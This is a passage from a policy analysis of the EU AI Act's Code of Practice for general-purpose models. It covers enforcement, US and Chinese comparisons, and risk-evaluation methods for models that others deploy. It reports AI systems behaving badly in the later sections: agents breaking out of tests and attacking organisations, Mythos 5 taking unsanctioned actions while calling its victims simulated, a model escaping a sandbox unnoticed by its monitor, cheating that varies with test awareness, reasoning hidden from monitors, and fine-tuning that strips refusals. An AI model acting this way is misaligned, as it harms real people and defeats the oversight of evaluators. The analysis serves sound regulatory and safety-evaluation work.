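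If the developer finds the risk acceptable, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes expected uses and justifies the decision to proceed. Under Measure 7.3(1)(b), it also explains "uncertainties and assumptions" about how others would use the model and build it into systems. The developer in the example might write that API customers will have a person check code before it runs on live systems. The AI Office can then ask what supports that assumption, and a later incident may show that it was wrong. This is probably the most useful provision in the chapter for models that others deploy, because it requires the developer to write down its assumptions.

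Under Measure 7.6(3), a developer may have to reopen its assessment and update the report if a material change in how people use the model, or in the systems that contain it, undermines the original justification. For its most capable models, a developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only through an API arguably falls under this rule, since it greatly changes what users can do with the model.

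Under Measure 10.1(2), the developer keeps a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how the software components build on one another. The developer keeps this description for at least ten years after release, and the AI Office can ask for it at any time.

### Whether the rules reward not knowing

Most of these provisions contain words that limit how far the developer has to look.

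| Provision | System context | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (b) | Architecture, other software, computing power during use | "as reasonably foreseeable" |
| Measure 2.2 | Scenarios for each risk | "appropriate" |
| Appendix 3.2 | Tools and scaffolds used with similar models | if "known to the Signatory" |
| Measure 7.2(2) | Conditions under which the justification would fail | "reasonably foreseeable" |
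| Measure 7.3(1)(b) | Assumptions about use and integration | None |
| Measure 7.6(3) | Changes in use or integration | "reasonable grounds to believe" |
| Measure 10.1(2) | How the model fits into AI systems | "insofar as the Signatory is aware" |

Lawyers generally read "reasonably foreseeable" as an objective standard that covers what a careful company in the same position would have anticipated, even if the developer never looked. "Aware" and "known", by contrast, depend on what the company actually knows. "Appropriate" is stricter than it sounds, because the chapter's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

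Of two developers that sell equally capable models to the same kinds of customer, the one that asks how customers use its model has more work to do and more documents that a regulator could use against it. Suppose it asks every large customer which tools are connected to the model and who reviews the outputs, and learns that an electricity company has given the model access to its control software. It then has to record that integration in detail, keep the record for ten years, and consider whether its Model Report still holds. A developer that asks nothing can write a short description under Measure 10.1(2) and may never acquire the "reasonable grounds" that would make it reopen its assessment.

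Other parts of the chapter, however, discourage developers from remaining ignorant of how their models are used. Signatories have to gather information about a model after release, so a developer that gathered none would breach the Code. They also have to widen their safety margin to reflect uncertainty, so a developer that knows less should need a wider margin. The second developer still has to state its assumptions under Measure 7.3(1)(b), where the AI Office would see an unsupported guess about customers. Adherence to the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 55 contains no exception for uses the developer has not heard about.

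How well these counterweights work depends on whether anyone checks. The chapter does not specify the size of the safety margin, so a developer that knows little could add only a token one. In November 2026, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is harder to verify what a company knew about its customers than to verify its compute or evaluation results.

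Developers therefore do benefit under the Code from not knowing how others use their models, though mainly in record-keeping and updates rather than in the assessment before release. The problem is worse for business supply than for open weights. A developer can ask an API customer about its product or require the information by contract, so a duty to make reasonable inquiries would solve much of the problem. The Code imposes no such duty. In recital (e), signatories only recognise that cooperation with licensees and system builders "may involve" agreements to share information. With a public download there is often nobody to ask, so it is hard to avoid limiting the developer's duties to what it is aware of.

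### How the rules fit open weights

The Code's main sanction is in Measure 4.2, which requires the developer to keep a model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", if the risk is unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be. The developer can take all these steps with a model it hosts, but it cannot recall published weights. Changing the licence, which Measure 4.2 mentions as one way to restrict a model, generally affects only later downloads.

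This means that managing the risks depends almost entirely on the decision before publication. Under Measure 4.2, a developer whose model fails the test must make sure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before going ahead. For a hosted model, it can keep that promise by tightening filters when a new attack appears. For published weights, the promise would have to hold indefinitely and cover scaffolds that nobody has built yet. No developer could guarantee this, so the realistic reading is that an open release needs a much larger safety margin than an API, although the Code does not state this explicitly. The glossary defines monitoring after release as ending once the model is no longer available on the market. A developer that takes down a dangerous file could therefore argue that its monitoring duty has ended, even though copies are still running.

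The security rules under Commitment 6 fit better. A signatory must protect its weights against theft until it securely deletes them or publishes them, since published weights can no longer be stolen. Putting a private copy on a hospital's servers does neither, so the duty continues. Appendix 4.2 calls for a registry of all the devices and locations where unreleased weights are stored, which on a natural reading includes the private copies a developer supplies to businesses.

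Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one openly downloadable model. A thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the exemption will cover more models as open models improve, and the Code does not define "inferior". A closed model could be weaker than an open one at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and a developer that compared the two by a general score could leave the closed model unprotected. The exemption makes sense only if developers compare models risk by risk, which its wording does not require. It covers only security, so developers of exempt models still have to assess the other risks.

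Open releases also affect which safeguards are adequate. Under Measure 5.1, developers choose mitigations that suit the model's "release and distribution strategy" and withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. A filter on the developer's servers may be adequate when people use the model through an API but have no effect once they download the weights and run it themselves. The measure's examples of mitigations include not publishing the weights at first, so a staged release counts as one.

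### Comparing a new model with an older one

Appendix 2 reduces the requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A developer that qualifies can skip outside evaluation for the risk in question and some of the later updates and publications. To qualify, it first needs a "safe reference model", which is either a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 or one that has since completed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

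The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario for it. Its scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known differences between the two models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code assumes a developer has this for its own models and for any model where it has all the information, including the weights, that it would need to carry out a full assessment itself. A rival's API model does not meet this condition. Outsiders can get the weights of a rival's open-weight model but usually can't see its training data or original test results, so it meets the condition only in part. A developer could still argue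 that it has sufficient visibility without meeting the condition, but it would have to widen its safety margin to cover what it does not know.

A company is more likely to compare an open release with its own hosted model. Suppose it trains a smaller model that scores below its API model on every benchmark, and then publishes the weights. Publication removes the controls that protect the hosted model, so someone could train away the refusals and run the result in private, even though the lower scores make the new model look safer. The scenarios are materially different and the safeguards are known to differ, so the new model should not qualify for the lighter route unless the reference model was itself an open release or the missing controls made no material difference. The AI Office would need to enforce this reading, because the benchmark comparison is the easiest part of the test to document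 and could end up being treated as the whole test.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example when new evidence shows that its risks were not acceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped. The developer can add restrictions to a hosted model during that time, but if it has already published the weights, the assessment would come too late to prevent their release.

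### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's first choice, with the formal powers in reserve.

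The AI Office used the lightest of those powers on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before regulators. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use once a model is public. The last question directly concerns systems that other companies run.

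Attention then shifted to accidents in developers' own tests. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and later asked for more detail on how they had changed their risk assessments.

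In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The outcome will affect when the duty to assess begins. It is unlikely to settle how far a developer must examine a customer's product, because the incidents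 did not involve one.

By September 2026, twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show it in some other way. Several of the developers whose open-weight models people build on most have not committed to the Code's detailed process.

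The AI Office can learn some of what happens downstream through a channel it has opened for system builders to report suspected breaches by the developer of a model they use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Staffing may limit what it can do with these reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

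The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, left Article 55 enforcement on schedule but delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as credit scoring. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules will require system builders to document their systems' risks and some deployers to assess the effects on people's rights. Until then, developers have less information from their customers than they would have had under the original timetable.

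Supervision is also split between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office enforces the rules for systems supplied by the same company as the model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office can therefore examine both the app and the model if the developer's own chat app causes harm. If the bank's assistant causes harm, a national authority would examine the assistant and the AI Office the model, and each would have to get some of the evidence from the other.

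### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes offering the model through an API, supplying a private copy and releasing it for public download. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The law has no exemption for open-source releases.

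California's SB 53 places lighter duties on a developer that deploys a model than EU law does. Before or when it deploys a new model, the developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish its safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 does not require developers to describe how customers have built the model into products, and it has no equivalent of the EU rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. A developer could reasonably read this as permission to concentrate on the model itself.

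New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment to include both the developer's own use of a model and making it "foreseeably available" to others. It would also have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports. Both laws face some legal uncertainty because President Trump ordered the Justice Department that month to challenge state AI laws in court.

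China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, so it attaches no legal consequences to deployment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first. The framework addresses both those who develop models and those who apply them, and since the first version it has warned that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it. China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public, expressly including those offered through an API. They do not cover companies that use a model only internally, and they do not mention publishing weights.

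| | Publishing weights | Supplying a business | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Counts as placing on the market | Counts as placing on the market | Risk assessment and mitigation, if the model has systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | Counts as deployment | Counts as deployment | Published report; larger developers add risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Counts as deployment | Counts as deployment | Similar to California, from 2027 |
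| China, TC260 framework 2.0 | No deployment test | No deployment test | Voluntary guidance |

Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework gives system context a larger formal role than either state law. It proposes grading risk by the AI's level of intelligence, the setting in which people use it and the scale of use. Before release, a developer that publishes weights can measure only the level of intelligence and has to estimate the setting and scale.

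## Testing a model for systems that other companies will build

Most of the products that will run on a new model do not exist when its developer has to assess the risk. The developer can still build a few systems of its own to stand in for them. Each of these reference systems is a complete setup, with instructions, tools, a scaffold and a computing budget, that resembles a group of systems the developer expects other people to build. (The name is unrelated to the Code's "safe reference model", which is an older model that a developer compares with a new one.)

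### Building the reference systems

Take again the developer that plans to sell a model through an API, publish its weights six months later and assess the risk of cyber offence. It begins by listing plausible uses. Contracts with existing customers, products built on its earlier models and reports of past attacks all help, and the list might run from support bots and coding agents to criminal hacking tools. The developer then groups the uses that need similar abilities and permissions, and builds one reference system for each group. An invented plan could look like this:

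| Reference system | Stands in for | Tools | Tokens per attempt | Refusals and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | An amateur asking for advice | None | 50,000 | On |
| Coding agent | Customers' software tools | Code editor, terminal, web search | 5 million | On |
| Attack agent | A skilled criminal group | The same, plus hacking tools and a replica of a company network | 100 million | Off |

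The budgets should be based on what the people in the second column could afford. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, one attempt by the attack agent costs $200. A criminal group could easily afford that, so the developer would have to explain why it didn't set a larger budget. The attack agent runs without refusals because attackers may find a way around refusals on the API, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model not to refuse.

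The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance from the model in each system. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions methods ranging from carefully written prompts to external tools. For the attack agent, engineers might rewrite the prompt, compare several scaffolds and train the model briefly on similar tasks. They need separate tasks for tuning and for the final measurement, or the score will partly reflect practice on the test.

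Someone also has to read what the model did, because a failure may come from a software bug or a refusal, and a success may come from cheating. AISI once gave a model a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. A table of scores would have shown only a failed task, but the model had also run code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

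After measuring, the developer extrapolates to budgets and tools it did not try. If the attack agent's score is still rising at 100 million tokens, the developer has found only a lower bound and has to estimate the score with a budget ten times larger. It then writes down its assumptions for the Model Report, making them specific enough that later events could show them to be wrong. It might state that no customer's agent can change settings in industrial control software, or that no criminal group will spend more than $20,000 on a single target.

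The original list of uses will have gaps. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) includes open-ended testing in its example safety framework under the Code so testers can look for behaviour nobody thought to measure.

### The two minimums in Appendix 3.2

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of understating what the model can do and the risk of being misled by a model that deliberately underperforms. The appendix also sets two minimum requirements, but a developer that meets both may still fall short of this general standard.

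Under the first minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios. A developer whose scenarios feature only amateurs could therefore test only what an amateur could elicit. The appendix sets no benchmark for skill, time or money, although the Code's glossary does for outsiders trying to break into a developer's systems. It describes them as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a testing team that takes only the 20 days, about a month, would have less time than such a group.

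It is better to ask, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. To answer that, the developer has to specify a sum of money and a period. But any period is arbitrary for published weights, because people can keep working on their copies indefinitely. The first minimum also doesn't cover harm without a misuser, such as when an agent damages a system while trying to do its job.

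The second minimum covers ordinary use and requires testers to match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". The developer must base that expectation on integrations planned or considered for the new model, and on current integrations of similar models if it knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of the new model. The quoted examples cover only software, so a developer could copy a customer's tools and scaffold while ignoring who uses the product and who checks its output.

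The reference to similar models helps least when a model is far ahead of the others. The Code defines a similar model as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A model with a new ability may have no such counterpart, and nobody will yet have built products that depend on it.

Some systems fall outside both minimums. For example, an electricity company might connect the model to its control software without telling the developer. The company is not misusing the model, and the developer neither planned the integration nor knew of a similar one. The developer would test such a system only because of the general standard or out of its own curiosity.

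### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. When each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 2%, the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

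If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer that reports only "2%" gives the correct figure only for someone who tries once.

Some developers give a model several attempts at each test task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published practices with Appendix 3.2. It records "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts works, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An automated attack that costs little to repeat could be tried many more than five times.

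A small test can also miss a risk from attackers who make more attempts than the tester did. If 2% of attempts succeed, a tester who makes 50 has a 36% chance of seeing no success. Even if the rate were 5.8%, all 50 attempts would fail one time in twenty, yet an attacker who made 100 would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the model always breaks into one of 50 software targets and never into the other 49. Its average success rate is 2%, but after 100 attempts at every target it has still broken into only one. Unequal difficulty always puts the average result below the 87% in the table. Defenders can lower it further by blocking an attacker after the first few failures. An attacker who learns from each failure raises it, because later attempts have better odds.

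Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked. Software exploits are easy to check, since the attacker can run each one against a private copy of the target. Checking a hundred proposed recipes for a toxin could take months in a laboratory, and someone who picks one at random has the same 2% chance of success as with a single attempt. An imperfect check helps to some extent. If it passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, an answer that passes is correct about 29% of the time.

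Developers should therefore publish results for each task, including the number of attempts and how an attacker would check whether each attempt had worked. A model that solves every task occasionally can have the same average score as one that solves only a few tasks reliably.

### How much compute, scaffolds and context change the results

The best measurements concern the effect of computing power. McFadyen and colleagues saw scores on cyber tests keep rising with larger budgets, and AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles faster at 50 million tokens per attempt than at 2.5 million. If both trends held for a year, that length would grow by a factor of 16 to 44 at the smaller budget and 160 to 560 at the larger one. A year is a long time to extrapolate trends this steep, but the gap between them is a good reason to raise the test budget with every release.

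The evidence on scaffolds is weaker. Big Sleep's discovery of a zero-day, for example, does not show how much its scaffold contributed. To measure that, testers would need to run the same model on the same dangerous tasks with and without the scaffold, at equal cost. The comparisons that Goemans and colleagues cite for other gains from outside the model mostly come from general benchmarks. Until developers publish more such comparisons for attack tasks, they have little basis for assuming a scaffold improves performance by any particular amount.

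Context can also change how safely a model behaves. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four compulsory risks. They gave each item to 18 models in five versions. Four altered the item, for example by changing its wording or framing, and the fifth placed the request in a simulated workplace with standing instructions, documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish the task. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted a model's worst response to each item instead of its average.

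That drop overstates the effect of context. A model that answers safely 90% of the time at random, whatever the wording, would have an average score of 90%. Its chance of answering safely in all five versions would be 0.9^5, or 59%, so its worst-case score would be 31 points lower even though context made no difference. In a blind check of a sample, a human rater also judged that 17% of the altered items no longer tested the original harm. The worst-case score is still the relevant one for an attacker who can rephrase a request until it works, but it is much less informative about a customer who asks once.

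### External validity and models that suspect a test

The Code requires tests to have external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test, as well as internal validity (accurate results within the test) and reproducibility. Developers can demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real conditions. They could do this without comparing their results with actual use. Such comparisons matter because, as *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out, practical obstacles can make attackers use a capability less often than a test suggests.

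Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and could resume most evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers therefore have to either build a convincing imitation of the internet or accept that tool access in the test differs from real use, and record the difference.

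Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in simulated settings and found the model's reasons for this belief invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. The developer in the example should do the same with its coding agent, since a customer's system could give the model equally poor grounds for believing it is in a simulation.

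Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. These remarks show awareness, but they do not show whether it changed the models' behavior.

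Testers may not be able to rely on such remarks for long. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. If a model does not mention a test, that is therefore becoming weaker evidence that it did not suspect one.

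AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A developer whose reference systems include a monitor should therefore retest the monitor with each new model rather than assume that the previous detection rate still holds.

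Test awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

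A small experiment on another company's models at first seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, because the added line hinted at what the test measured. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

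Developers often don't report how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic published about Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice it made. cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without that estimate, a business customer cannot tell which way to correct the published results.

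Hsu and Arnesen's method is one way to find out, but it needs records of real use. A developer can collect these from its own products and, where contracts allow, from its API. Nobody can collect them for a model that people run on their own machines, so an open-weight developer has to use the estimate from a hosted version and assume that it also applies to the copies people run themselves.

### Choosing tests in proportion to the risk

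Running every model through the most demanding test would be expensive. The AI Office could not require it without good reason, because measures under EU law must be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these three conditions to model testing. Its two lead authors work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

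An evaluation is suitable if it is informative enough about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues ask whether it reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in performance, relates to the specific risk and follows sound measurement practice. For example, a benchmark can no longer detect changes if every new model gets full marks. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes both the cost and the intrusion on the developer's business. An evaluation is balanced if this burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained.

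They propose starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones when the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

- **HonestCyberEval** shows the model the specific pieces of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to run. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, while success is only a weak sign of danger.
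- **BountyBench** comes closer to how security experts work and covers more of the attack process, but testers have to set up several connected systems.
- **CyberGym** tests the whole process of finding and exploiting flaws on a larger and more varied set. It gives the most reliable results and appears to cost the most.

A regulator might require the first test from every developer and the others only if there are signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues include open availability, integration into other systems and the number of potential users among the early signs that could guide this choice. They also weigh the burden of testing against the developer's size and consider how far the developer created its own constraints. For example, a large company that allowed a week for testing before a planned launch would have a weak case for claiming it lacked time.

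The proposal leaves the hardest decision open, since Mougan and colleagues set no threshold for moving to a more demanding test and say that the final balance requires a normative judgment. The less demanding first tier can also miss capabilities. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will often look like a clear failure in a short test, as will a model that deliberately underperforms. Testers should allow many attempts even in the first tier before they treat a failure as conclusive.

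The first tier may be of little use for frontier models. Mythos Preview had already completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, so the developer of a model at that level would probably go straight to the demanding tests. The tiers save more work for developers of smaller models, or when testing for risks where a strong model has no obvious advantage.

The Code uses a similar progression but limits what a lighter test can replace. Under Measure 1.2, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run lighter evaluations at chosen points, such as when they give the model more computing power or new affordances. They must still complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. Recital (a) allows methods below the state of the art only if they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk.

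### Whether any set of reference systems is enough

Even a careful developer will not anticipate everything its customers build. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and customers also choose the scaffold, the budget and the users. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to foresee all the capabilities others will draw out, even if it adjusts its elicitation to realistic attackers.

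When testing for capability, a developer can use one strong reference system in place of many weaker ones. If an attack agent with good tools and 100 million tokens cannot break into a network, a support bot running on the same model almost certainly can't either, so the developer does not need to test every support bot. The reference system needs to be at least as strong as anything a plausible attacker would build, and this approach can fail if an attacker has a better scaffold or data that the developer lacks.

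The objection is much stronger for behaviour, because no single system is the worst case for all the others. In the team experiments described earlier, Mythos Preview's teams did far worse than its single agents on one task and nearly as well on the other. Extra tools, different instructions or a second agent can make a model act more safely in one product and less safely in another. A developer that tests behaviour in three reference systems has no sound way to extend the results to a fourth system of a different kind.

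A developer that supplies an API can improve its sample after launch by asking customers what they have built and adding similar reference systems. In the example, the developer would have six months to do this before publishing the weights. But the API customers accepted filters and account checks, so they are a poor guide to the people who will download the weights to avoid both.

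## Testing open-weight models after modification

People who download a model's weights can retrain it before they use it, so the version that causes harm may not be the one the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a model that passed its evaluation can have derivatives that would have failed it, and that nobody has to test those derivatives before people use them. A few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can be enough to remove a model's safety training. A customer can try the same thing through an API that offers fine-tuning, but the provider can detect the attempt and cut the customer off.

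An evaluator of open weights therefore has to estimate how dangerous the model could become as well as how dangerous it is at release. For a given budget:

worst-case capability = highest score among all the variants that someone could make with that budget

The released model counts as a variant that takes no work to make, so the worst case can't be lower than the released model's score. Testers can make only a few of the possible variants, so the highest score they find is a lower bound on the worst case.

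Fine-tuning is the best-studied way to modify an open-weight model. People can also merge two models, remove some of a model's weights, compress the weights, or alter the model's internal states while it runs. Casper and colleagues note that all of these can weaken safeguards, but that researchers testing tamper resistance have mostly tried fine-tuning. People can also weaken safeguards by accident, because further training on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

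### How a tampering test works

In a tampering test, the developer modifies its own model before release to find out what others could do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of open weights. In the earlier example, the developer that plans to publish its weights after six months of API sales first decides how much money, skill, data and time to assume an adversary has. An amateur might only remove the model's refusals, or download a copy from which someone else has removed them. A well-funded group might also train the model to be better at attacks. The developer needs a separate variant for each adversary, because removing refusals exposes abilities the model already has, while further training may add new ones.

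The testers then modify the model, preferably several times with different settings, because one failed attempt may only reflect poor settings. They also check that each variant still works on ordinary tasks. Clumsy training can damage a model so badly that it fails at everything, which would make a low score on harmful tasks falsely reassuring.

Next, the testers measure each variant with realistic tools and computing budgets, such as those of the attack agent described earlier, and compare it with several baselines. The released model shows how much the modification changed, and other open-weight models show what people can already download. Human experts and fixed danger thresholds show how capable the variant is in absolute terms. Ideally, the testers would modify the other open-weight models in the same way, or the new model will seem more dangerous relative to them than it is.

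### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. It had postponed the release in July to allow more safety testing, according to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, its own data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. To imitate this adversary, they trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. They used the same software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

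The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained variants to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not do this for AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because they judged that the model was far from a dangerous level.

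The comparison models were three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

For the biology variant, Wallace and colleagues combined training in web browsing with public and internal biology datasets. They used four main benchmarks:

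| Benchmark | Task | Expert baseline | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | One point above o3; comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 and the experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
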